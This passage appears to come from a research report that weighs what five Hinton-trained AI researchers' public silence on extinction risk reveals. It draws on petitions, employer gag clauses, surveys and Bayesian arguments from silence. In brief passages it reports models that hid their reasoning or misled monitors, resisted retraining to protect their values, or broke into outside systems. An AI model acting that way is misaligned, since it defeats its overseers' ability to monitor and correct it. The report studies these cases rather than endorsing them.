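- Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind wrote an influential 2006 paper on deep networks with Hinton and Yee Whye Teh. If he was Hinton's postdoc at the time, which no source found confirms, he would join Sutskever as a second Hinton-trained signer.
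- Roger Grosse has posts at Anthropic and in Hinton's old department at Toronto. No source found shows that he trained under Hinton, and working in the same department is not enough.

### The five had colleagues who signed

Working at xAI or Google DeepMind did not rule out signing the extinction statement. Two of Ba's xAI co-founders signed it. So did Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, co-founder Shane Legg and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, along with research engineers there who had no executive power.

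Some of the signers had worked closely with the five. David Silver wrote the 2013 Atari paper with Mnih and Graves, and Gregory Wayne co-wrote the neural Turing machine paper with Graves. Karim Beguir runs InstaDeep, the company Graves later joined. Huw Price, who also signed the 2015 letter and the red lines call, was academic director of the Leverhulme Centre when Ghahramani was its deputy director. Vincent Conitzer, like Salakhutdinov, is a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon.

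Given these connections and the coverage in newspapers around the world, the five had probably heard of the statement. But the connections are poor evidence of what any of them thought about it. Silver and Mnih agreed on how to train a network to play Breakout, which is no reason to expect them to agree on the chance of human extinction.

### How many on the roster have a public stance?

Three of the sixteen have a known public stance on catastrophic risk, and no two of them agree:

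- Sutskever signed the extinction statement and runs a company whose declared aim, as its name suggests, is to make superintelligence safe.
- LeCun has argued for years, in interviews and on social media, that fears of AI wiping out humanity are misplaced.
- Salakhutdinov accepts that models could become very dangerous but rejects the scenario in which AI takes full control.

Ghahramani comes close with a remark about "longer-term risks", and Ba with a forecast of self-improving AI. Mnih and Graves have no known statement. The other nine (Brown, Neal, Zemel, Dayan, Rasmussen, Frey, Teh, Ranzato and Dahl) do not appear among the available signers. But nobody has searched their interviews and talks as closely as those of the five, and a check of petitions alone would have missed Salakhutdinov, so three is a minimum.

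Sutskever is the only one of the sixteen with a confirmed signature on any of the five statements after 2015. By this measure, the five researchers this report covers are typical of those Hinton trained, since ten of the other eleven have no confirmed signature either. Names missing from the incomplete lists could change that, but the red lines call, which has a full list, fits this pattern.

### What a missing signature can mean

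Sutskever's record shows why one missing signature should not be given much weight. He signed statements in 2015, 2023 and 2026 but is not on the red lines list. Anyone who checked only that list would have grouped him with Mnih and Graves, even though he had already endorsed the view that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

*International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page about meetings between scientists from China and the West, lists Hinton himself as a signer of the Beijing and Venice statements but not the Oxford one. The Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed all three. Hinton's name is most likely missing because he did not take part in the Oxford meeting.

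Some people are missing from the lists because nobody asked them to sign. Organisers usually start with people they know, so a list that opens with Hinton and Bengio reflects whose support they sought as well as who was worried. This explanation weakens with time, because the Center for AI Safety put a form on its website that let people add their names after an email check. A researcher who missed the first round could have signed later.

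Others dislike the wording. A researcher might think extinction is possible but find the comparison with nuclear war alarmist, or might support red lines but consider the end of 2026 an absurd deadline for a treaty. The pause letter lost support for similar reasons among people who shared its concern. A more specific demand gives people more to object to, so a missing signature is weaker evidence of how a researcher views the danger.

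Some researchers avoid petitions altogether. They may think that collecting famous names is a bad way to settle a scientific question, or they may prefer to give evidence to a parliamentary committee, as Ghahramani did. Checking whether a person signs petitions on other subjects would help test this. Not signing any letter about extinction is more significant for someone who has signed many about research funding and autonomous weapons than for someone who never signs anything. No such comparison exists for the five.

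The remaining possible reason for not signing is disagreement, and LeCun is the clear example. He had signed an open letter about AI before, and he was famous enough that reporters noticed his absence within a day. His well-known statements on the subject explain why he didn't sign, but Mnih and Graves have made no such statements.

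## Why might a researcher say nothing in public?

If a researcher has not explained their silence, outsiders can only list possible reasons and look for evidence that each one affects people in AI. An employer might forbid or discourage talking about AI risk, colleagues might make it uncomfortable, or the researcher might have nothing definite to say.

### Why Hinton spoke out only after leaving Google

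In One Decision's podcast interview *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), Hinton called it "a myth" that he had to leave Google before he could tell the truth about AI, as the popular story has it. He said he left because he was 75, kept forgetting things and could no longer program well. He chose only the exact date so that he could talk about the risks at a particular meeting. Sara Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that in May 2023 he gave two reasons for leaving, his age and a change of mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. He did not think Google had done anything wrong.

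Hinton has said that his boss at Google offered to let him stay, do safety research and say what he liked. He declined because he thought nobody can take a company's money without being influenced by its interests. "Inevitably, you'll do self censorship," he told One Decision. Such self-censorship is hard to detect in other researchers because, unlike a ban written into a contract or memo, a sentence dropped from a talk leaves no record.

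Hinton also said he thought many people in big companies were "downplaying the risks publicly", and named Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, as someone who understands the risks and wants to act. This is only Hinton's impression, though he spent ten years at Google. Downplaying a risk also requires saying something reassuring about it, and no known statement by Mnih or Graves does that.

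### Contracts and publication rules at Google DeepMind

DeepMind formally restricts what some of its staff may say. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report that many employees at DeepMind's London office had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, to get the job. Dozens of them joined a discussion about the agreement, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*.

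The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, based on the same report, adds that the promise continues after a person leaves. Google said it had no plan to enforce the promise against former staff. It has begun to drop the clause from new contracts but has not changed old ones. One employee argued that if Google can't enforce the clause, its purpose must be to "intimidate people".

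This could apply to Mnih and Graves, who both worked at DeepMind, and it could still bind Graves now that he has left. Ghahramani is a vice-president at Google DeepMind, but he came to it through Google and may have a different contract. The sources found do not show whether any of the three signed such an agreement.

Even for someone who did sign, the clause covers only criticism of the company. Saying that AI might wipe out humanity is not obviously a criticism of Google, though a cautious employee might feel that it is when Google is building the AI. A researcher who said the opposite could hardly breach the agreement. The clause could therefore explain why a worried researcher keeps quiet, but not why an unworried one does.

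DeepMind also began vetting research papers more strictly before publication, according to seven current and former DeepMind scientists cited in a Financial Times report, which The Next Web covered in *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report as saying that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to researchers, DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

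These rules seem to have had a mainly commercial motive, and they apply to papers, so they could explain an unpublished technical result much better than an unstated opinion. They also came long after the papers that made Mnih and Graves well known.

Google had reacted badly to unwelcome research before. In 2020, Google researcher Timnit Gebru co-wrote a paper on ethical problems with large machine-learning models. According to Vice, Google told her to retract it and then fired her, though Google described her departure as a resignation. Vice included this account in an article about DeepMind distancing itself from a different paper, which argued that AI could end humanity and had an author with a post at DeepMind.

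DeepMind's attitude has changed since then. In April 2025 it published a 145-page safety paper, which gives risks that "permanently destroy humanity" as clear examples of severe harm (Nolan, 2025). After that, a DeepMind employee who mentioned extinction was repeating what the company had already published.

### OpenAI's exit terms and whistleblower law

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise.

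The next month, current and former staff of OpenAI and DeepMind published an open letter, which Hinton endorsed. Robson (2024) reports in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction* that they asked AI companies to let former employees publicly raise concerns about risk. The signers argued that the companies have a lot of information about the dangers of their systems that outsiders can't see.

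None of the five is known to have worked at OpenAI, but the OpenAI case is a reason to be cautious about Ba, whose contract with xAI is not public. If an agreement can forbid people to mention it, the lack of any report of one is only weak evidence that none exists.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some AI workers legal protection. It covers employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models, whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such a company may not punish these employees, or use a contract to stop them, when they report either of two things:

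- that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk;
- that it has broken the law's own rules, such as the duty to publish a safety framework.

SB 53 sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, which is lower than the threshold in this report. The law protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe what they disclose and who disclose it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority to address it. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such disclosures.

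SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover general opinions about AI risk. An engineer who says on a podcast that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone would not be protected, because the statement reveals no specific danger and a podcast audience is not among the recipients the law lists. The law would protect the same engineer for telling the attorney general that a particular model had escaped its test environment and that managers were ignoring it.

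The law probably did little for the five. Ba was at xAI for only the first six weeks it was in force, and it would have protected him only if the safety efforts he reportedly led were of a kind it covers. Staff in London depend mainly on British whistleblowing law, which voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. Such a disclosure must also convey information, for example that someone's safety is in danger, and the conditions are stricter for a worker who goes to the press. Both laws help people who have information to disclose, so they offer little to a researcher who has only an opinion.

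### Google staff who have talked about extinction

Several people have discussed the risk of human extinction from AI while working at Google DeepMind. Lila Ibrahim, its chief AI readiness officer, told Royle (2026) that the chance of AI wiping out humanity is "not zero" and that any more exact figure would be a guess. She had signed the 2023 extinction statement, and three years later she still thought it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk".

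Rohin Shah, who leads the company's work on AGI safety and alignment, has spoken more openly, and is more optimistic than many people in his field. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) In a podcast interview recorded in December 2025, he told Robert Wiblin that AI systems could plausibly end up with goals catastrophically different from ours, and that this possibility justifies a lot of work. But he had seen no argument strong enough to make him expect it by default.

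One of his reasons was that developers were then running reinforcement learning on tasks that lasted a week at most. He argued that a model trained this way would most naturally learn to seek rewards soon, and would be less likely to develop the ambitious long-term goals that would make it seek power. He also thought that most known examples of models lying or scheming look quite different from a capable AI pursuing a bad goal of its own. For example, in one Anthropic experiment, a model tried to protect its values from retraining, which its developers had arguably trained it to do.

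Shah was speaking seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and may see some of this differently now. But he could say it publicly, even though some of it was unflattering to Google. He advised people outside the companies to think of them as "apathetic" about safety, because each can manage only a few improvements at a time.

Ibrahim and Shah are weak evidence about ordinary researchers, because talking about risk is part of their jobs. Google employees' protests against the company's deal with the Pentagon are better evidence, although they concern a different subject. More than 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal, and several criticised it in the press and on social media, as Fortune (2026) reported in May. They were attacking a decision their own employer had just made, which is riskier than giving an opinion about AI in general. Many Google staff also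 signed Pacing the Frontier, although some withheld their names.

Others waited to speak until they had left their jobs. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that two DeepMind researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly about AI. Chughtai thought that AI might be advancing faster than research on controlling it, and Engels said advanced systems could do serious harm within five years. *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (CNA, 2026) describes the first of these warnings as part of a series that began with a resignation from Anthropic the week before. People who become alarmed are more likely to resign, and resigning over safety gives them an obvious occasion to explain why, so the timing doesn't necessarily mean that DeepMind had been keeping them quiet.

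Employer limits are therefore real but leaky, and they fit the five unevenly:

- **Ghahramani** is the likeliest to feel them, since he is a senior executive and spoke for Google when he gave evidence to the House of Lords.
- **Mnih** could have felt them at DeepMind, where a researcher without a safety role has less reason to speak than Shah does.
- **Graves** now works for InstaDeep, whose head signed the extinction statement, so only his old DeepMind contract is likely to matter.
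- **Ba** worked for Musk, who has himself put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Worry about extinction would not have contradicted his boss, though criticism of xAI might have.
- **Salakhutdinov** has a university post and spoke anyway.

### Spiral of silence and pluralistic ignorance

People also keep quiet because of what they think others believe. In 1974 the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a theory of this called the *spiral of silence*. People dislike being isolated, so they watch which opinions seem to be gaining ground. Those who feel outnumbered speak less, which makes their view look rarer than it is and discourages others who share it from speaking.

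Suppose 40 of a laboratory's 100 researchers are worried about extinction and 60 are not. If half of each group speaks up, 20 of the 50 speakers are worried, which matches the laboratory's true share of 40%. If only a quarter of the worried researchers speak up, and half of the rest still do, the worried share of speakers falls to 10 out of 40, or 25%. If five of those ten then notice how few they are and go quiet, the share drops to 5 out of 35, or 14%, although nobody has changed their mind.

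The effect seems to be weak in general. Jörg Matthes and colleagues pooled 66 studies in 2018 and found a correlation of only about 0.1 between how much support people thought their opinion had and how willing they were to express it. Differences in perceived support would then account for about 1% of the variation in willingness to speak. The effect was larger in conversations with family, friends and neighbours, whose disapproval matters more. It may also be larger among close colleagues, but that is an extrapolation.

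*Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when many members of a group privately hold a view but each believes that few others do. The classic example is a 1993 study by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, which found that Princeton students were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student was. In the imaginary laboratory, the 40 worried researchers would be in this position if each concluded from corridor talk that only 14% of their colleagues agreed with them.

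A direct test for pluralistic ignorance in AI would ask researchers what they think about extinction and what they believe their colleagues think, then compare the answers. AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers the first question in an anonymous 2022 survey. The typical respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing extinction or something similarly bad, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. So it was common for researchers to privately put the risk well above zero before Hinton spoke out. This is consistent with pluralistic ignorance but doesn't establish it, since the respondents may have known that others agreed.

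In a 2023 interview, *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, Shah gave his impressions of opinion inside the company, which he said varied widely. Some colleagues had seen DeepMind as a place to do interesting research and had not thought much about AGI, but became more open to arguments about risk as AGI came to feel close. He also said that people's beliefs depend on what those around them say, and expected this to be true of AI researchers too. This differs from the spiral of silence, because someone who adopts their colleagues' opinion has no differing opinion to hide.

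Social pressure can keep either worried or sceptical researchers quiet, depending on the workplace. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reports. A junior researcher there who thought extinction was a silly idea might well say nothing, as could a worried researcher in a university department full of sceptics.

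Pressure to hide worry explains the five researchers' silence before 2023 more plausibly than their silence now. Since 2023, colleagues of Ghahramani and Mnih at DeepMind, Graves's boss and Ba's boss have all publicly treated extinction as a serious possibility, so a researcher who shared that view would have been agreeing with respected people in the field.

### Ordinary reasons

Some researchers may have said nothing because nobody asked them. Salakhutdinov's views are on record because two interviewers asked him about Hinton's warnings, and Ghahramani mentioned longer-term risks when a member of the House of Lords asked him about safety standards. The sources found include no interview in which anyone asked Mnih or Graves about AI risk. Reporters usually go to executives and people already known for their opinions.

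A researcher may not take a stance even when asked directly. Around the time of the 2023 AI safety summit, the Royal Academy of Engineering asked Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind vice-president and one of Mnih's co-authors on the Atari paper, about the risks of the most advanced AI. He answered that "figuring out what the risks are" was one of the biggest challenges, that AI's effect depends mainly on how people use it, and that companies should test their models carefully. He did not mention extinction or loss of control. His answer was sensible, but someone with almost any view on catastrophic risk could have given it.

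The field's culture may also play a part. In his 2023 interview, Shah called machine learning "fairly allergic to conceptual arguments". Theories of how neural networks work have often failed to predict experimental results, so researchers have learned to ask for experimental evidence. A person with that habit might think it unprofessional to give an opinion on extinction, which nobody can test in advance. This explanation would fit Mnih and Graves, whose reputations rest on methods that demonstrably worked, but it would fit most of their colleagues equally well.

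A researcher might say nothing because they dislike the kind of publicity Evan Hubinger received. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Axios reported that many people treated this as a public-relations blunder or a marketing trick, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. An industry researcher who said the risk was tiny would be suspected of protecting their employer.

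Most of these reasons could silence people with opposite views:

| Reason for saying nothing | What a worried researcher might think | What an unworried researcher might think |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of publicity | A headline with my name in it won't make AI safer | Correcting an exaggeration isn't worth a week of angry messages |
| Deference to specialists | The safety researchers make this case better than I could | I suspect they are wrong, but I haven't read enough to argue |
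| Unsettled views | It could be 5% or 30%, and I can't defend either | It is probably under 1%, but I can't prove it |
| Other priorities | I can do more by working on the problem quietly | I would rather work on proteins |

Ghahramani helped to run a centre on the future of intelligence, so deference is an unlikely reason for him to say little. Ba announced his forecast on X, so he probably isn't quiet because he dislikes publicity. Either reason could apply to Mnih. Graves has written and spoken publicly about his own methods, so he doesn't avoid attention altogether.

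One ordinary reason applies only to unworried researchers, who may see little need to discuss a risk they consider negligible. LeCun holds this view and often argues about it in public, but he may like arguing more than most researchers do.

Hinton is the best-documented example of a researcher who long said little about extinction. He told One Decision that he had always thought the dangers were far off and that there would be plenty of time to consider them once the technology began to work. He now regrets not thinking about safety sooner. By his account, he said little for most of his career because he was not yet worried, not because he was hiding a fear. He later changed his mind, so another researcher's silence may not reflect a settled view.

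### Private worry at Anthropic and OpenAI

The best recent evidence that people say different things in private and in public comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, where none of the five is known to work. Mills (*Scoop*, Axios, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and found that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their company's strongest unreleased models could be made safe to release. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

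Her sources said these models were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Researchers also told her they feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. In August, a source had already described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers at the labs, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

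The unnamed researchers were evidently willing to tell a reporter things they would not say under their own names. But private and public views differ less than this suggests. Altman and Anthropic's alignment lead had both spoken openly about the pace of development, and Mills doesn't describe anyone who was reassuring in public and frightened in private. Her report shows only that some worried people stay anonymous, not that quiet people are worried.

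Her findings also may not extend to Mnih, Graves, Ghahramani, Ba or Salakhutdinov, because her sources were reacting to particular models that they or their colleagues had tested. Graves works at a company that focuses largely on biology and Salakhutdinov works at a university, so they have probably never seen those models. Ghahramani and Mnih may have seen comparable ones at Google, but the report doesn't cover Google. Ba left xAI nine months before the report appeared.

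The sources were also not a random sample, even of the two companies. Reporters find people who are willing to talk, and people with a warning to give have more reason to talk than people who think everything is going well. Anthropic also presents itself as the company most concerned with safety, which probably attracts people who were already worried. Mnih and Graves, by contrast, joined DeepMind shortly before it became best known for a program that played Breakout.

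## How much does silence reveal about what a researcher believes?

Silence is weak evidence of what a researcher thinks about AI risk. On plausible assumptions, learning that someone has signed no statement on extinction lowers the chance that they are worried from 40% to 39%. The estimate depends far more on the initial 40% than on the silence. That 40% is the *base rate*, or how common the worry is among AI researchers as a whole, and it has to come from surveys.

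### How many AI researchers are worried?

The newest surveys measure different things. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked AI researchers to name their biggest worry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked academics, engineers and safety specialists whether they agreed with statements about risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked specialists in AI risk how likely a catastrophe was by 2030.

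*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025 by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which researchers estimated the probability of outcomes as bad as human extinction. That survey question is the closest to Hinton's own estimate.

| Survey | Date | Respondents | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome |
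| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | About 4% | 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry |
| Field | Published in February 2025 | 111 | 10% | 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | 272 | 20% of the invitations they could track | 18 of 24 AI risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 |

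The results of 3% and 77% come from different questions, so they don't contradict each other. O’Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk was at 3.4%. Adding alignment and control (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) brings the total to at most 8.4%, since one answer could fall into several categories.

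In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a member of the team calls this "a clear corrective to the media hype surrounding existential risk". It does correct the idea that researchers think about little besides that risk, but a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about criminals, who are already using AI.

Among Field's respondents, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both statements, though they sound opposed. Field also found that 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or had only heard the name. This is the technical term for Hinton's point that AI systems with very different goals will tend to adopt the same subgoals, such as protecting themselves. Many researchers may therefore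 have no considered opinion of his main argument.

Saeri and colleagues used the *Delphi method*, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The highest estimate after three rounds was a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. But they defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. A severe cyberattack could qualify while doing far less harm than Hinton warns about. Their respondents had experience in AI risk or governance, and the team acknowledges that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Their answers are a poor guide to what people who build AI systems, such as Mnih and Graves, think.

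Grace and colleagues came closest to asking the relevant researchers what they believe about AI risk. In 2022 they wrote to people who had published at two leading AI conferences, and in 2023 to people who had published in six leading venues. They asked respondents to imagine machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

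The median estimate for the worst outcome was 5% in both years, while the mean fell from 14% to 9%. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one, but nearly half of them gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions, assigned at random. The table shows the 2023 results.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Share giving at least 10% |
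|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 41% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 51% |

The last result is odd. Extinction from losing control of AI is only one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Different people answered each version of the question, and chance or the wording must have shifted the answers by a few points.

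These figures are three years old. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but searches found no published results. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the estimates of 241 language models with those of researchers, and in November 2026 it still used the 2023 answers for the researchers.

### Who answers, and does the wording push them?

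The usual objection to these surveys is that worried people are more likely to respond. Only 15% of the researchers contacted for the 2023 survey responded, so the share of all those contacted who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance could have been anywhere from about 6%, if none of the nonrespondents did, to 91%, if all of them did.

Some people decline surveys because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective.

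Self-selected groups can also give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered a nearly identical question before an event about extinction began. Their median was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers. The audience answered more than two years later and differed from the researchers in other ways, but people who come to such an event are clearly not typical.

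Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that most researchers could not have known what the survey was about. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, and about 95% of people who answered any questions finished the survey. Only 10% had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who had thought about the subject little or very little gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

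This defends the 5% median well but the 38% less well, because two groups can have the same median and still differ in how many members go above 10%. The true share behind that 38% would be about 23% if worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as the others, and about 17% if they were three times as likely. Grace's evidence makes a threefold difference hard to believe, but it can't exclude a smaller one.

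O'Donovan and colleagues have a different complaint, arguing that asking for a probability of extinction treats researchers as forecasters, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Their open question avoids these problems, though a smaller share of the people they invited took part. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed responses from 4,260 people, 4.3% of the 99,516 they invited, and say some self-selection is likely.

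There is some evidence that wording can greatly change people's estimates. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000). In the FAQ, Grace doubts that researchers who wrote 5% meant anything so small, since they could have written 0% or 1%. That seems right for most of them, but the experiment does suggest that nobody should treat these numbers as careful forecasts.

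A 2022 survey of computational linguists didn't ask for answers in percentages. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of its 327 respondents found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That is close to the 38% from 2023, though the question was quite different.

It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that 40% are worried, if "worried" means giving an outcome like extinction at least a 10% chance, the bottom of Hinton's usual range. The true share could easily be 20% or 50%. Senior researchers answered much like junior ones in 2023, which slightly supports applying the figure to well-known people. But nobody has surveyed Hinton's former students, and they may differ from other researchers.

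### When does an argument from silence work?

In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze", a racehorse disappears from its stable at night and the dog there does not bark. Sherlock Holmes concludes that the dog knew the visitor. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (2012) uses the story as an example of an *argument from silence*, which treats a missing report as evidence about what happened. Holmes's inference is strong because a dog would almost certainly have barked at a stranger. The article's other example, Paul's letters, is harder to interpret. The letters contain few details of Jesus's life, but Paul may have known plenty and had no reason to include them.

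The philosopher Timothy McGrew breaks the inference into three questions, which Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, applies to early Christian history:

1. If the event happened, how likely is the author to have noticed it?
2. If the author noticed it, how likely are they to have recorded it?
3. If they recorded it, how likely is the record to have survived and reached us?

Multiplying the three answers gives the chance that we would have a record. If each is 0.9, that chance is 0.73, and finding no record raises the probability that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, the chance of a record falls to 0.30, and finding none raises the probability only to 59%, so a missing record can be weak evidence even when each step is fairly likely.

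Researchers who are worried about AI risk will know that they are, but it is much less certain that they would say so in public. Contracts, colleagues or a lack of interest can keep people quiet. A search may also miss what they did say.

Milstead's main example has a longer chain. The Victorian writer Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius never mentions Papias referring to them. For the argument to work, Papias and Eusebius must each have noticed the Gospels and written about them, and both records must have survived. If each of these six steps has a probability of 0.6, Eusebius's silence raises the probability that Papias did not know the Gospels from 50% to only about 51%. Finding a researcher's views through news coverage depends on a similar chain. The researcher has to say something,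 a reporter has to think it worth printing, and the search has to find the article.

*The epistemology of absence-based inference* discusses the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's term *epistemic coverage*. Roughly, we have coverage of a subject if our sources would have told us were a given claim about it true. Coverage of Hinton is excellent. If he said that AI was harmless, newspapers would report it within a day, so the lack of such reports is strong evidence that he has not said so. Coverage of Graves is thin because his public record consists mostly of technical work.

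If a signature would make it more likely that someone is worried, the lack of one must make it less likely, at least slightly. For this reason, the philosopher Elliott Sober argues that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can't be literally true. It is correct only in the sense that the change in likelihood is usually small.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to judging missing evidence purely by how strongly we expected to find it. Scientists who study the distant past often use missing evidence even though they had little hope of finding any, and Brewer defends the practice because it leads them to investigate related hypotheses. A researcher's silence can be useful in the same way, as a reason to find out whether anyone asked them about AI risk, what their contract allowed and whether they gave interviews in another language.

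### One missing signature in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much not signing a well-known statement on extinction should change the 40% chance that a researcher is worried. All the numbers here are assumptions. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 AI researchers are worried, that 5% of them sign the statement, and that 0.5% of the others also sign, perhaps as a favour to a colleague.

| | Signed | Did not sign | Total |
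|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Not worried | 3 | 597 | 600 |
| Total | 23 | 977 | 1,000 |

Of the 977 who did not sign, 380 are worried, which is 39%. The same calculation with probabilities is

P(worried, given no signature) = (0.40 × 0.95) ÷ (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.995) ≈ 0.39

where 0.95 and 0.995 are the chances that a worried and an unworried researcher do not sign. Dividing 0.95 by 0.995 gives the *likelihood ratio*, which measures the strength of the evidence. It compares how probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the observation is worthless as evidence. Here it is 0.955, so a missing signature is nearly worthless.

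A signature is far more informative than silence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.005 = 10, and 20 of the 23 signers in the table (87%) are worried.

The 5% figure is roughly right. Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023. If 40% of a group that large were worried and 5% of the worried ones signed, there would be 400 signatures. The 2023 extinction statement has at least several hundred, though many of its signers are not AI researchers.

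Famous researchers are more likely to receive a personal invitation to sign, so 5% may be too low for some of Hinton's former students. Suppose 30% of worried researchers and 2% of unworried ones would sign. A missing signature would then lower the probability that a researcher is worried from 40% to 32%, which is a real change, but about a third of non-signers would still be worried.

Silence is stronger evidence if someone has asked the researcher directly. Suppose half of worried researchers would give no view when asked, compared with 90% of unworried ones, who might not have thought about it much. Silence would then lower the probability that a researcher is worried from 40% to 27%. The sources found don't show any of the five in this position. Ghahramani came closest at the House of Lords, but the question was about safety standards.

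Silence can raise or lower the probability that a researcher is worried, depending on who the researcher is. An employee of an AI company may find it easier to tell a reporter "I'm not worried" than "I am". If 70% of worried employees and only 50% of unworried ones avoided the question, avoiding it would raise the probability that an employee is worried from 40% to 48%.

The next table shows that the starting figure matters much more than a missing signature. It uses the original assumptions about signing, and 0.5 and 0.9 for the direct question.

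| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Starting at 20% | Starting at 40% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signature | 0.955 | 19% | 39% | 49% |
| Gave no view when asked directly | 0.56 | 12% | 27% | 36% |
| Signed | 10 | 71% | 87% | 91% |

Raising the starting figure from 20% to 50% raises the result for a non-signer by 30 percentage points, while the missing signature changes it by about one. These results describe an imaginary researcher about whom we know nothing else, so reporting that Mnih, for example, has a 39% chance of being worried would misuse them.

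### Why five silences do not add up

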